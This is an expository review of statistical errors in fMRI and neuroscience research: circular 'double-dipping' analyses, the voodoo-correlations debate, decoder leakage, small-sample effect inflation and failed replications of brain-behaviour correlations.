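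Lieberman and colleagues raised a related objection about sample size. The random-number simulation used ten people, and noise is much less likely to produce a correlation above .8 with 18. Among 10,000 independent voxels of pure noise, about 27 will have a correlation above .8 in a sample of ten people, about nine in a sample of 12, and on average fewer than one in a sample of 18. Vul and colleagues replied that 18 was the average for all the surveyed studies, while those that reported correlations of .8 had an average of 12 people and none had more than 16. In his commentary, Yarkoni went further and argued that small samples were the main cause of the inflation.

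*Voodoo?*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, also criticized the simulation, on the grounds that it contained 100 million independent data points while a real smoothed fMRI study has only about 10,000. But 100 million is the total across all 1,000 simulated experiments. Each had 100,000 data points, ten times as many as a real study, not 10,000 times. With ten people and only 1,000 independent locations, noise would still produce two or three correlations above .8, so the slides were also wrong to say that a true correlation of zero cannot give such a result. Their objection to the article's statement that the circular correlations "mean almost nothing" was stronger, because a number with an unknown upward bias is a poor estimate but can still be evidence of a real relation.

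### The ceiling and the survey

Several critics disputed the ceiling of .74. The NIMH slides summarised their objections that a scan becomes more reliable as researchers collect more data from each person, and that some questionnaires are more reliable than the article assumed. Both points could raise the ceiling for a particular study, but they don't help the rejection study much because, as the slides noted, it collected only seven and a half minutes of scanning per person.

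Nichols and Poline objected that the correlation in a single sample can be well above the ceiling. For example, they put the margin of error for 25 people at about .4 either way, so that an observed .9 would be "entirely consistent" with a true .7. That margin is too wide for high correlations. By the more exact method they mention in a footnote, 95% of samples of 25 people should give a correlation between about .42 and .86 if the true value is .7. With 12 people, the range is about .21 to .91, so their point holds, as Vul and colleagues conceded, but it does not explain why most of the high values came from circular analyses.

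The Psychologist reported that Lieberman had told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest in January that the survey had missed around 50 correlations, nearly all of which worked against its conclusions. The final count of missed correlations was 54. Vul and colleagues added all but 35 of them to the published version. Those 35 came from one exploratory analysis whose relevance they disputed. Including them did not change the main finding that circular analyses had produced most of the correlations above the ceiling.

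The critics also called the survey's questions ambiguous. Vul and colleagues invited anyone whose study they had misclassified to write in, and reported in May that no errors had come to light. But according to the NIMH slides, at least one researcher believed that Vul and colleagues had misread both a paper and the survey response about it, so there may have been errors after all.

Jabbi and colleagues also argued that many central findings in social neuroscience do not rest on correlations across individuals. This is correct, and the article does not contradict it. A study can show that exclusion activates a region on average without testing whether the region is more active in people who feel more hurt. Jabbi and colleagues further argued that independent laboratories had replicated the correlations. Vul and colleagues answered that this depends on the claim being replicated. To replicate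 the size of a correlation, researchers would have to choose the region independently and measure it in new people, and as far as Vul and colleagues knew, nobody had done so for any of the circular results. Repeating a circular analysis would only repeat the bias. Replicating a location is easier, but researchers must first define how close two clusters have to be to count as the same place.

Critics also complained that the article had singled out social neuroscience. In *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition"* (2009), the statistician Lazar described the problem as a form of selection bias that was neither new nor unique to fMRI. Vul and colleagues agreed and compared it to the "file drawer" problem, in which researchers publish significant results and leave the rest unpublished. In a circular analysis, researchers make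 the same kind of selection within a single study, from thousands of voxels.

### A threshold that lets noise through

The article also charged that some papers had misused a cluster threshold, which was more serious because it concerned detection. Such a threshold accepts voxels at a fairly lenient p-value if enough of their neighbours also pass. The idea is that noise tends to affect isolated voxels, while real activity spreads over an area. If noise in each voxel were independent, the chance of ten particular voxels all passing a limit of .005 would be .005¹⁰, or about one in 10²³.

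Smoothing undermines this reasoning. Eisenberger and colleagues had blurred their images over 8 millimetres, more than twice the width of a voxel, so when one voxel passed by luck, its neighbours tended to pass too. Using simulations, Vul and colleagues estimated a false-positive rate of about one in 500 per voxel, rather than the one in a million the study had claimed, so pure noise nearly always produced a cluster.

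This error also weakens Lieberman and colleagues' defence. If the printed correlation only describes the voxels that passed the threshold, then passing it is the only evidence that any correlation exists, and the rejection study's threshold was wrong. Distress and anterior cingulate activity might still be related, but the published test gave little reason to believe so.

None of the commentaries showed that the threshold was sound, and according to the NIMH slides, it was indeed wrong. The slides also said that Vul and colleagues had miscalculated their first attempt at a correction and fixed it after an email. Neuroskeptic considered the threshold error "pretty much fatal" to a result, and circular estimation more common but less serious. In their reply, Vul and colleagues named two papers that contained the threshold error.

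### What the dead salmon demonstrated

People often mention Bennett and colleagues' dead salmon scan, from the same period, alongside the voodoo correlations, but it illustrates a different mistake. Its false results came only from uncorrected tests. The researchers did not then estimate the strength of any effect in the voxels that passed, so the analysis was not circular. Correcting the tests removed the false results, but it would not have reduced a circular correlation of .81 to .56.

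Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that he wanted to encourage the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected statistics to start correcting them. Some bloggers had already taken the scan as evidence that the fish was still thinking, or that it had a soul.

A more lasting misreading is that the salmon study proves fMRI in general cannot be trusted. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, found the study "consistently misreferenced" in this way, mostly by people outside the field but frequently within it too. Taylor and colleagues did not count the cases. They put much of the blame on the paper's only figure, which shows the coloured clusters before correction. Only the text mentions that the clusters vanished afterwards.

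The original data have been lost, so Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead salmon, this time with a flashing checkerboard as the stimulus. Clusters again appeared only when the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also plotted the estimated size of the response, which the original figure had left out. In many places inside the fish, the test statistic was fairly high but the estimated change in signal was very small.

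## 2009–2010: double dipping in decoders and region analyses

Critics had complained that Vul and colleagues singled out social neuroscience. In the same month as that exchange, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) traced the error through brain research in general. Researchers who record from single neurons often select the neurons that respond to a stimulus for further analysis, and researchers who measure electrical activity at the scalp select sensors in the same way. Decoders can have the same problem, even when researchers train and test them on separate data.

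Kriegeskorte and colleagues specified in their definition that selecting part of the data and then analysing that part distorts the result whenever the final statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect in question does not exist. This means that selection biases the result if, over many repetitions of an experiment in which the null hypothesis is true, voxels that do well on the selection criterion also tend to have a high (or low) final statistic. If the two are unrelated, researchers can safely use the same data for selection and analysis. Selecting the amygdala by its anatomical outline, for example, cannot favour noise in either direction.

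Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguished circular analysis from selective reporting, in which each published result is accurate but others go unpublished. They compared selective reporting to showing only some of one's photographs, and circular analysis to retouching them, though they thought most researchers who analyzed data circularly did so inadvertently.

To see how common the error was, they examined every fMRI study published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one nonindependent analysis. Another 20 (14.9%, reported as 14%) did not describe their methods in enough detail to tell.

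A single circular bar chart was enough to put a paper on Kriegeskorte and colleagues' list of 57, even if its main claim rested on other evidence, and nobody could tell from the published text how large the distortion was. So they did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong. They illustrated a fairly harmless case with a figure from one of Kriegeskorte's own earlier papers, in which some bars were biased but the conclusions did not depend on them.

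### Why a flat boundary can separate 100 points

The most extreme form of double dipping is to test a decoder on its own training data. A decoder can often classify these data perfectly even if they are pure noise, because it overfits, meaning that it adapts to the noise in the data as well as to any real effect.

A linear decoder multiplies the signal in each voxel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If each voxel is an axis, every activity pattern is a point in space, and the decoder's rule is a flat boundary with one label on each side. With one voxel, the points lie on a line, and a cut-off can separate any two of them. With two voxels, the points lie on a plane, and a straight line can separate any three of them, however they are labelled. A straight line can't separate four points if two with one label sit at opposite corners of a square and two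 with the other label sit at the remaining corners. With three voxels, a flat plane can separate any four points.

Each extra voxel lets a flat boundary separate one more point, so in 100 dimensions it can separate any 101 points, and therefore any 100. The only exceptions are special arrangements, such as three points exactly on one line, which noisy measurements practically never produce.

Algebra leads to the same result. Suppose a study has 100 patterns from 100 voxels, half of them for stimulus A and half for stimulus B. We want voxel weights that give every A pattern a weighted sum of +1 and every B pattern a weighted sum of −1. That makes 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns, which have a solution unless one pattern is a linear combination of the others. This is true wherever the numbers came from, so perfect accuracy on the training patterns is no evidence that the region distinguishes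 A from B. If the patterns are noise, the same weights will label new ones correctly only about half the time.

Adding patterns reduces the problem gradually. A flat boundary in 100 dimensions can still separate half of the possible labellings of 202 points, according to a formula T. M. Cover published in 1965.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no published study in their field that had tested a decoder on its own training data, because researchers widely understood that this was unacceptable. But selecting voxels also assigns weights, 1 to the chosen voxels and 0 to the rest, and like any other weights, these partly fit the noise. Many researchers nevertheless treated selection as a preliminary step and did not keep the test data out of it.

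Even an ordinary average is slightly overfitted to its data. Measurements lie closer to their own average than to the true average, so statisticians divide by n − 1 rather than n when they estimate a variance from n measurements. This corrects the bias exactly, but there is no general formula for correcting the bias from selecting voxels, because it depends on the noise, the threshold and the unknown true effect.

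### A decoder that succeeded on random numbers

In their first example, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used real scans of volunteers looking at pictures of objects from different categories. In one task, the volunteers judged whether the object was animate, and in another whether it was pleasant. The researchers tried to decode both the category and the task from the inferior temporal cortex, a region on the lower side of the brain that helps people recognise objects. They treated each combination of category and task as a separate condition, and proceeded as follows:

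1. Using all the runs, compare every pair of conditions in each voxel, and keep the voxels in which any pair differs at p < .001.
2. Set the odd-numbered runs aside for training and the even-numbered runs for testing.
3. In each half, average the activity patterns for each condition.
4. For each pair of conditions, give a test pattern the label of whichever training pattern it correlates with more strongly.
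5. Count the correct labels. Guessing would get 50%.

Accuracy was above 90% for both category and task. When the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers, the same procedure gave equivalent results.

The error is in step 1, which used the test runs to choose the voxels. Steps 2 to 5 look sound, because they never used the same run for both training and testing. In step 1, a voxel of pure noise passes only if two conditions happen to differ strongly across all runs combined. This almost always requires a difference in the same direction in both halves, so the selection picks voxels whose noise is consistent between the training and test data.

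A simplified case shows how strong the effect is. For one voxel and one pair of conditions, let u be the chance difference in the odd runs and v the chance difference in the even runs, both in standard units. The difference over all the runs is (u + v)/√2, and its magnitude must exceed 3.29 for the voxel to pass at p < .001. For u and v to have opposite signs, (u − v)/√2 must be even larger in magnitude. But (u − v)/√2 is independent of (u + v)/√2, and its magnitude exceeds 3.29 by chance only once in a thousand times. At least 99.9% of the selected voxels therefore have differences in the same direction in both halves, compared with 50% of unselected ones. As a result, the noise pattern that the decoder learns from the odd runs is also present in the even runs.

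When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75%, which was still significant and agreed with an earlier study. Nothing in the original analysis had shown that the category result was exaggerated and the task result unsupported.

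Cross-validation fails in the same way if researchers select the voxels once, using all the data. They have to repeat the selection in every fold, using only that fold's training data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues admitted that this is cumbersome because the chosen voxels change from fold to fold.

Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016), in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, demonstrate the problem in a way that is easy to repeat without brain scans. They generated 160 samples with 20,000 random features each. A decoder's accuracy was 91% when they selected features on all the samples before testing it, but between 45% and 56% when they selected them correctly. They apply the same rule to rescaling, so researchers who standardise their data should calculate the mean and standard deviation from the training set alone and use those values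 for the test set too.

### A false difference in a truly active region

In 2009, several defenders of the field argued that a proper correction for multiple tests protected a study's conclusions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues' second example uses such a correction. They simulated a scan of 18,000 voxels at 200 time points, with four conditions, A to D. They made a block of 100 voxels equally active in A and B and inactive in C and D, then added noise and smoothed the result. Next, they searched for voxels more active in A than in D, using a cluster threshold that kept the chance of any false alarm in the whole volume below 5%.

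The search found the right region, and the researchers then averaged the activity of its voxels and compared A with B, whose true difference was zero. In 100 repetitions of the simulation, the region appeared significantly more active in A than in B 20 times at p < .05 and nine times at p < .01. A valid test would have produced about five such results at p < .05 and one at p < .01.

The false difference came mainly from the edges of the region, where noise determines whether a voxel passes. A voxel there is more likely to pass if noise has raised its signal in A or lowered it in D, but noise in B has no effect. The region's average for A is therefore too high, while its average for B is accurate. Vul and colleagues had found the same kind of mismatch in the study of jealousy.

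This result shows that circular analysis can produce false positives as well as the inflated effect sizes at issue in the debate over correlations. The correction worked for the first test, since the region really was active, but it did not control errors in a second test on the same voxels, which produced false positives at four times the intended rate.

The distortion was still much milder than in the decoding example. The voxels had to form a cluster in a smoothed image, which left less freedom to fit the noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues expected larger distortions when researchers select scattered voxels or use high-resolution scans that contain more and noisier voxels.

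Sorting measurements into groups can cause the same problem as discarding some of them. In another simulation, the researchers gave 500 neurons random responses to four conditions and grouped them by the condition that each responded to most. On average, each group then appeared to strongly prefer one condition. This is bound to happen, because the largest of four random values from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.03, and the other three average −0.34. With around 125 neurons per group, this gap is highly significant, even though new recordings from the same neurons would show no preference.

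*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes a related case. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a set of neurons, so they group the neurons by their activity before treatment. Activity then seems to increase in the neurons that started low. But some of them started low only because of noise, and would have moved back towards their usual level without treatment.

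### Why orthogonal contrasts can still be dependent

Researchers often try to avoid circularity by selecting voxels on one contrast and testing another. They might select voxels that respond strongly to conditions A and B together (A + B), then test whether the responses to A and B differ (A − B). The contrast weights, [1, 1] and [1, −1], are orthogonal because their dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Many people took this to mean that the selection could not bias the test.

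The guarantee holds only if noise affects both conditions equally. Suppose that a study has 40 trials of A and 10 of B, with independent noise of variance 1 on each trial. Averaging reduces the variance to 1/40 for A and 1/10 for B. The relation between the two contrasts under the null hypothesis is

covariance of (A + B) and (A − B) = variance of A − variance of B = 1/40 − 1/10 = −0.075

Because this is not zero, the selection introduces bias. If noise has raised a voxel's A + B by one unit, on average 0.8 of that unit comes from B, the noisier estimate, and 0.2 from A. The voxel's A − B is therefore 0.6 too low on average, and the selected region will seem to respond more strongly to B.

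The general condition for a standard regression includes the design matrix X, a table of which conditions were present at each time point. If c and d are the weights for selection and testing, written as columns, the condition is

cᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹d = 0

This assumes that noise at one moment is unrelated to noise at the next, which is untrue of fMRI. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also derived a longer condition that allows for such dependence, and confirmed it by selecting the top 1% from 200,000 series of pure noise. Selecting on A + B did not bias A − B when trial numbers were equal and noise was independent, but either unequal trial numbers or strongly dependent noise was enough to cause bias. They thought the bias from dependent noise might be small in many fMRI studies, but advised checking.

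Researchers can easily create unequal designs by accident. A study might alternate faces with places and objects, so that faces appear for as long as the other two categories combined. Selecting voxels that respond to pictures in general would then bias a comparison of faces with the other two categories. The problem is likely whenever researchers sort trials by behaviour, such as correct and incorrect answers, because the volunteers' responses then determine how many trials each condition has.

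One solution is to weight each condition by its number of trials when selecting, which amounts to averaging all the trials together regardless of condition. In the example above, 40 × A + 10 × B has a covariance with A − B of 40/40 − 10/10 = 0. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) formally analysed this "flattened average" for recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*.

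Selecting data by even a well-chosen average rules out some later tests. *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* gives an example from research on replay, in which the brain repeats a learned sequence forwards or backwards. If researchers select the replay speeds at which the average of forward and backward replay is strong, they can't then test forward replay alone, because it is part of the average they used for selection.

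### The proposed policy

Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed that researchers first ask whether they need to select anything. A whole-brain map corrected for multiple tests treats every location alike and avoids the problem. If researchers need a region of interest, they should try to show that the selection is independent of every statistic they will report. If they succeed, they should use all the data for both selection and analysis, since splitting the data would only reduce statistical power.

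If researchers cannot demonstrate independence, they should select with one part of the data and test with another. For fMRI, the paper recommends putting the odd runs in one half and the even runs in the other. Splitting alternate images from the same run between the halves doesn't work, because noise lasts for several images and would appear in both.

If researchers cannot split the data, they could in principle simulate the effect of the selection and correct for it, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no study that had done so. As a last resort, researchers could publish the circular result and mark each biased comparison in the figure.

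The policy puts the burden of proof on the researcher. Selection can bias results in ways that are hard to foresee, so researchers cannot assume an analysis is sound just because they see no problem with it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggested running the complete analysis, including the selection, on random numbers or on a brain region where no effect should exist. An apparent effect in such data reveals a fault, but finding none does not prove that the analysis is sound.

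They were not persuaded by the objection that splitting the data leaves too little power. If the best valid analysis is too weak, they wrote, researchers need more data or should accept the null hypothesis. Accepting the null goes too far, since a weak study that finds nothing is poor evidence that nothing is there. Their better suggestion was that researchers willing to risk more false positives can loosen the significance threshold to 0.1 or 0.2, which at least makes the risk known.

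### What critics from different camps agreed on in 2010

A year later, five participants in the debate wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010). They were Kriegeskorte; Vul; Nichols, who with Poline had defended the field; Lindquist, who had thought that Lieberman and colleagues made a good case; and Poldrack, who with Mumford had reanalysed a circular correlation. Each participant answered 14 questions in no more than 100 words per question, and the five then wrote joint answers where they could.

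All five agreed that circular analysis was a problem in the field, that circular estimates were not useful measures of effect size, and that nobody should base a statistical inference on them. They thought slight distortions were common and severe errors less common. None wanted to discourage exploring data, provided researchers labelled the results as exploratory.

Nichols, Vul and Poldrack disagreed about how much harm circular analysis had done. Nichols believed that it often biased estimates but caused very few false positives, and he was more worried about studies that failed to correct for multiple tests. Vul guessed that a third to a half of published fMRI papers contained at least a slight distortion. Poldrack had no doubt that some published findings were entirely noise, but he thought such cases were relatively uncommon. He thought they were most likely when researchers combined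 a circular analysis with a faulty correction.

Researchers also disagreed about whether to publish circular estimates at all. Kriegeskorte and Vul said no. Nichols and Lindquist would allow them if they were clearly labeled and the study had detected the effect with a valid test, and Poldrack generally wanted a noncircular estimate reported alongside them. Nichols considered plots of selected data crucial for experts, who use them to check for outliers. Poldrack thought researchers should always look at such plots but not publish them. Vul considered them no more helpful than a hand-drawn picture, and more misleading because they look like evidence.

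The dispute reflected a disagreement about what imaging studies are for. Nichols wrote that "life is too short and research budgets too limited" to scan one group to locate an effect and a second group to measure it, so researchers had to choose which question to answer. Vul agreed with Lindquist and Gelman's 2009 argument that detecting a non-zero effect answers very little. Researchers have to compare effect sizes to find out which region matters most for a mental function. Vul's argument is the stronger one when researchers claim to reveal a person's temperament, because a weak relationship is almost no guide to any individual.

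In their most useful joint answer, the five agreed that what counts as independent data depends on the claim. In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues had written that a second experiment on the same people was an independent replication for that group. Nichols objected in 2010 that two datasets from the same people share those people's peculiarities. They concluded that new runs from the same volunteers are enough for a claim about those volunteers, such as whether a decoder can tell one person's tasks apart. A claim about people in general, such as a correlation between anxiety and activity at a fixed location in the brain, requires different people.

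In *The A Team Sets fMRI to Rights*, the blogger Neuroskeptic wrote that the paper contained little new theory but a lot of common sense. He admitted that he had published circular plots without a disclaimer, and said the practice was routine.

### How common the error has remained

No later survey seems to have repeated the 2009 count on comparable papers. *Double dipping revisited* (Button, 2019) concluded that the error still occurred ten years later, but gave no new figure. The available evidence comes from reviews that covered narrower subjects and used different definitions.

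The clearest example is *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a review of 86 imaging studies of language after a stroke, which faults ten for circular region analyses. Two chose regions using the same data they then compared. The other eight chose regions in one group and compared that group with another. If the first group consists of healthy people, the regions fit the noise in their scans, so patients can appear to respond more weakly even if they don't. The ten studies are about 12% of the total, well below the 42% for 2008, but a review of one clinical topic can't show that the error has become rarer overall.

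Decoders of psychiatric diagnoses seem to have a worse record. *Towards a brain‐based predictome of mental illness* (2020) reports that many studies first tested the whole sample for differences between patients and healthy people, then trained a decoder on the features that differed, which is the same mistake as in the decoding example. Another review, *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, found that studies often selected features on the full dataset before cross-validation. Neither review gives a percentage. In *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness* (2026), which covers patients with disorders of consciousness, 13 of 30 studies either did not report how they validated their results or did so inadequately, so that figure includes poor reporting as well as actual errors.

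The problem also extends beyond brain research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches a model, for example when features are selected using all the data. The total includes only papers in which someone had already found leakage, so it doesn't show how common leakage is.

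In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 210 studies that had used cross-validation to compare models, and found a different mistake. In 97% of the studies, and 84% of those in neuroscience, the researchers tested the difference between models as if scores from separate folds were independent, although the folds share most of their training data. In simulations with two equally good models, the usual tests gave a significant difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%, and 77% of the time when the cross-validation was repeated 30 times. This mistake can occur without selecting features on the test data, and it can make the claim that one model beats another unfounded even when each model's accuracy is estimated fairly.

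Researchers have made more progress on correcting for multiple tests, which five researchers had named in 2010 as an aggravating problem. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) found that 95.6% of 388 papers from 2017 reported corrected statistics. Some researchers still defend uncorrected thresholds. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024) found that, of 225 papers from 2019 to 2022 that cited Lieberman and Cunningham's 2009 defence of such thresholds, 152 did so to justify their own.

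Button thought preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, was also necessary. Otherwise, researchers could see an interesting result first and then find an apparently independent reason for choosing the region that produced it. Of more than 28,500 studies registered on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, between 2013 and March 2019, only 102 concerned fMRI, although journals published 26,068 fMRI articles in the same period.

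She also explained why so few researchers split their data. The average fMRI study in 2015 had only 19 participants, so splitting them would leave nine or ten people to choose a region and about as many to test it. Most researchers instead kept the full sample and chose regions from an anatomical atlas or a separate scanning task. An atlas works well for a small, well-defined structure such as the amygdala but poorly for a large one such as the medial prefrontal cortex, and a separate task gives noisy results with only 19 people.

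## 2009–2020: how small samples inflate effects without a circular step

The remedies of 2009 stop researchers from measuring an effect in the same data they used to find it. A small study can still produce an inflated estimate if its results are published only when they are significant. Suppose a team scans 25 people, outlines the amygdala by anatomy before anyone looks at the questionnaires, and computes a single correlation with anxiety. This analysis is not circular. Suppose also that the true correlation is .10. A value this low is reasonable, since Wu and Chang (2025), in *From big associations to big practices*, conclude that any true link between the main personality traits and brain structure is extremely small.

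With 25 people and a two-sided significance threshold of 0.05, only correlations stronger than about .40, positive or negative, are significant. If the true correlation is .10, a study that estimated it accurately would report no significant effect, and any significant estimate would be at least about four times too large in magnitude.

A standard approximation shows how often a study reaches that value. Across samples, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), which is .213 for 25 people.

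1. Convert the true correlation of .10, which gives .100, and the exact cut-off of .396, which gives .419.
2. To be significant and positive, an estimate must land (.419 − .100)/.213 = 1.5 standard errors above the true value. This happens in about 6.8% of studies.
3. To be significant and negative, it must land (.419 + .100)/.213 = 2.4 standard errors below the true value, which happens in about 0.7%.

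Out of 1,000 such studies, about 925 find no significant correlation, 68 find a significant positive one and seven find a significant negative one. The average correlation across all 1,000 is close to the true value of .10, but a reader who saw only the 75 significant results would find an average strength of about .47. In roughly one in ten of those results, the more anxious people would seem to have the weaker response, when the reverse is true.

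Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Here it is about 7.5%, while the usual target is 80%. To reach that target for a correlation of .10, the team would need about 780 people:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84)/0.1003]² + 3 ≈ 780

In a sample of that size, any correlation beyond .07 is significant, so an accurate estimate can pass.

### Yarkoni's explanation of the high correlations

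Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, used this argument to explain the correlations that Vul and colleagues had criticised. He imagined a study of 20 people that tested ten regions chosen by anatomy, each with a true correlation of .4, which is very large for psychology. Correcting for ten tests lowers the p-value threshold to 0.005 and raises the correlation needed for significance to .60. Each region has a 13% chance of reaching significance, so on average the study detects 1.3 of the ten real effects. When Yarkoni simulated 10,000 such tests, the significant correlations averaged .69.

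He concluded that Vul and colleagues were right about the inflation but wrong about its main cause, which he thought was low power combined with strict thresholds. The two causes call for different remedies. If a team tests one region chosen in advance and publishes whatever it finds, its estimate is unbiased, however small the sample. But publishing every result does not remove the inflation that comes from searching for the best voxels.

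Low power also distorts where an effect appears to lie. Yarkoni supposed that neuroticism correlates at .3 with the response to unpleasant pictures in half the brain. A whole-brain analysis of 20 people would probably find only one or two small spots, with correlations of about .75 to .80, so a weak and widespread relation would look strong and local. Low power can also make a region look specific to one trait when it isn't. If a region truly correlates at .5 with one trait and .3 with another, a study of 20 people has a 62% chance of detecting the first correlation and a 24% chance of detecting the second, so it can easily find one and miss the other.

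Small samples inflate effects much less in studies that only test whether a region responds on average than in studies that test correlations. With 20 people and a significance threshold of 0.001, the power to detect a large average response (0.8 standard deviations) is about 40%. The power to detect a correlation of roughly equivalent size (0.36) is 2.6%.

Yarkoni also had some evidence from real scans. Gray and Braver had scanned 14 people in 2002 and reported correlations of −.63 to −.84 between a personality trait related to extraversion and activity in the anterior cingulate. When Gray and colleagues repeated the work with 53 people in 2005, the correlation was −.28. Yarkoni knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more participants that had reported a correlation of .8. That absence is hard to explain if such correlations are real, because they should be easier to detect in a larger sample.

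### Errors of size and sign

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, gave the two kinds of error names. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. A Type M error is one with the wrong magnitude, and they measure it by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. Both depend on how large the true effect is relative to the standard error. For normally distributed estimates and a limit of 0.05, their method gives:

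| Power | True effect, in standard errors | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.1 | about 1 in 800,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | about 1 in 14,000 |
| 17% | 1 | 2.5 | about 1 in 110 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 3.7 | about 1 in 20 |

Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%.

A large sample can still fall into this range. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study by Kanazawa of 2,972 people, which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = .015). Known influences on the sex ratio at birth mostly shift it by less than two percentage points, so Gelman and Carlin expected any true difference to be well under one point. The standard error was 3.3 points, so only differences of more than 6.5 points could be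 significant. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result would be eight times too large on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

The calculation requires a guess at the true effect. Gelman and Carlin insist that the guess come from outside the study, because a significant estimate from a small sample is already inflated. A researcher who puts that estimate into a power formula will conclude that the study was big enough.

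Not everyone finds the new terms useful. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends reporting the smallest effect that could have reached significance, which in the amygdala example is a correlation of .40. Calculating that figure requires no assumption about the true effect size, and reporting it makes the risk of inflation just as clear to readers. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not usually use these tools because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance.

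### How low power is in neuroscience

Button, Ioannidis and colleagues estimated the power of actual studies in *Power failure* (2013). According to *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017), Button's team used 49 meta-analyses, covering 730 studies, that were published in 2011 and labelled as neuroscience in the Web of Science database. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, and the team used each pooled effect as a stand-in for the true one. They calculated how likely the median-sized study in each meta-analysis was to detect an effect of that size. The median power was 21%. It was 8% in a separate set of 41 meta-analyses that compared the brain structure of patients and healthy people, and 18% and 31% in two meta-analyses of animal research.

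Low power makes studies miss real effects, and it also makes their significant results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 40 of the 800 false hypotheses will produce significant results. With 80% power, 160 of the true ones will as well, so 80% of the significant results are correct. With 21% power, only 42 of the true ones will, and the share of correct results falls to about half. Those 42 effects will also tend to be overestimated. National Geographic reported that the team called this the "winner's curse", because a scientist lucky enough to discover an effect in a small study tends to overestimate its size.

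Nord and colleagues reanalysed the same data and objected to summarising them with one number. They calculated power for all 730 studies and found a similar median, 23%, but the values fell into four clusters, some with high power. Much of the lowest cluster came from 234 studies that had tested single genes for links to disorders. Median power was 11% for these studies, 50% for psychology and 32% for the 65 imaging studies.

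Nord and colleagues also pointed out that power has no useful meaning when there is no effect to detect. One meta-analysis found no link between a gene variant and multiple sclerosis, with a pooled odds ratio of 1.00. Its studies all had a calculated power of 5%, whether they included fewer than 150 people or more than 3,000, because calculated power equals the false-positive rate when the effect is zero. Seven of the 49 meta-analyses found no significant effect. Leaving them out raised the median power only to 30%, and Nord and colleagues thought even that might be too high, since some of the excluded effects could be real but small.

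The reanalysis is a good reason not to apply the 21% to any particular study, but its 32% power estimate for imaging is still far below 80%. Nord and colleagues acknowledged that their power estimates are upper bounds if journals favoured significant results, because the pooled effects would then be too large.

### Seventeen correlations, tested again

The most direct test of whether published correlations are inflated is to measure them again in new people. *A purely confirmatory replication study of structural brain-behavior correlations* (Boekel, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2015) did this for 17 correlations from five studies. The original studies had related behaviour to brain structure, such as a region's grey matter volume, rather than brain activity.

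Before looking at any data, Boekel and colleagues published their analysis plan online and sent it to the original authors, who agreed to it. The original authors also supplied maps of the regions where they had found their effects. Boekel and colleagues could therefore run one test per effect in 36 students, without searching for effects or choosing voxels. For each test they computed a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. By convention, a factor below 3 is too weak to decide between the hypotheses.

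| Behaviour and brain measure | People in original | Original r | Replication r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of speed and accuracy; one white-matter tract* | 9 | .93 | .03 |
| Number of Facebook friends; grey matter in five regions | 125 | .30 to .35 | −.14 to .18 |
| Size of real-world social network; right amygdala | 65 | .26 | .30 |
| Sensitivity to reward and fun-seeking; white matter, four effects* | 51 | .51 to .58 | −.28 to .15 |
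| Distractibility; grey matter in two regions | 144 | .38 and −.28 | .22 and −.19 |
| Control of attention; cortical thickness in three regions | 132 | −.13 to −.21 | −.14 to −.19 |
| Alertness; cortical thickness in one region | 132 | −.26 | .16 |

\* Affected by a later-discovered processing mistake.

For 16 of the 17 effects, the Bayes factor favoured the absence of a correlation over a correlation in the predicted direction. The exception was the link between real-world social networks and the amygdala, for which the evidence was weak. Boekel and colleagues wrote that they had failed to replicate any of the 17.

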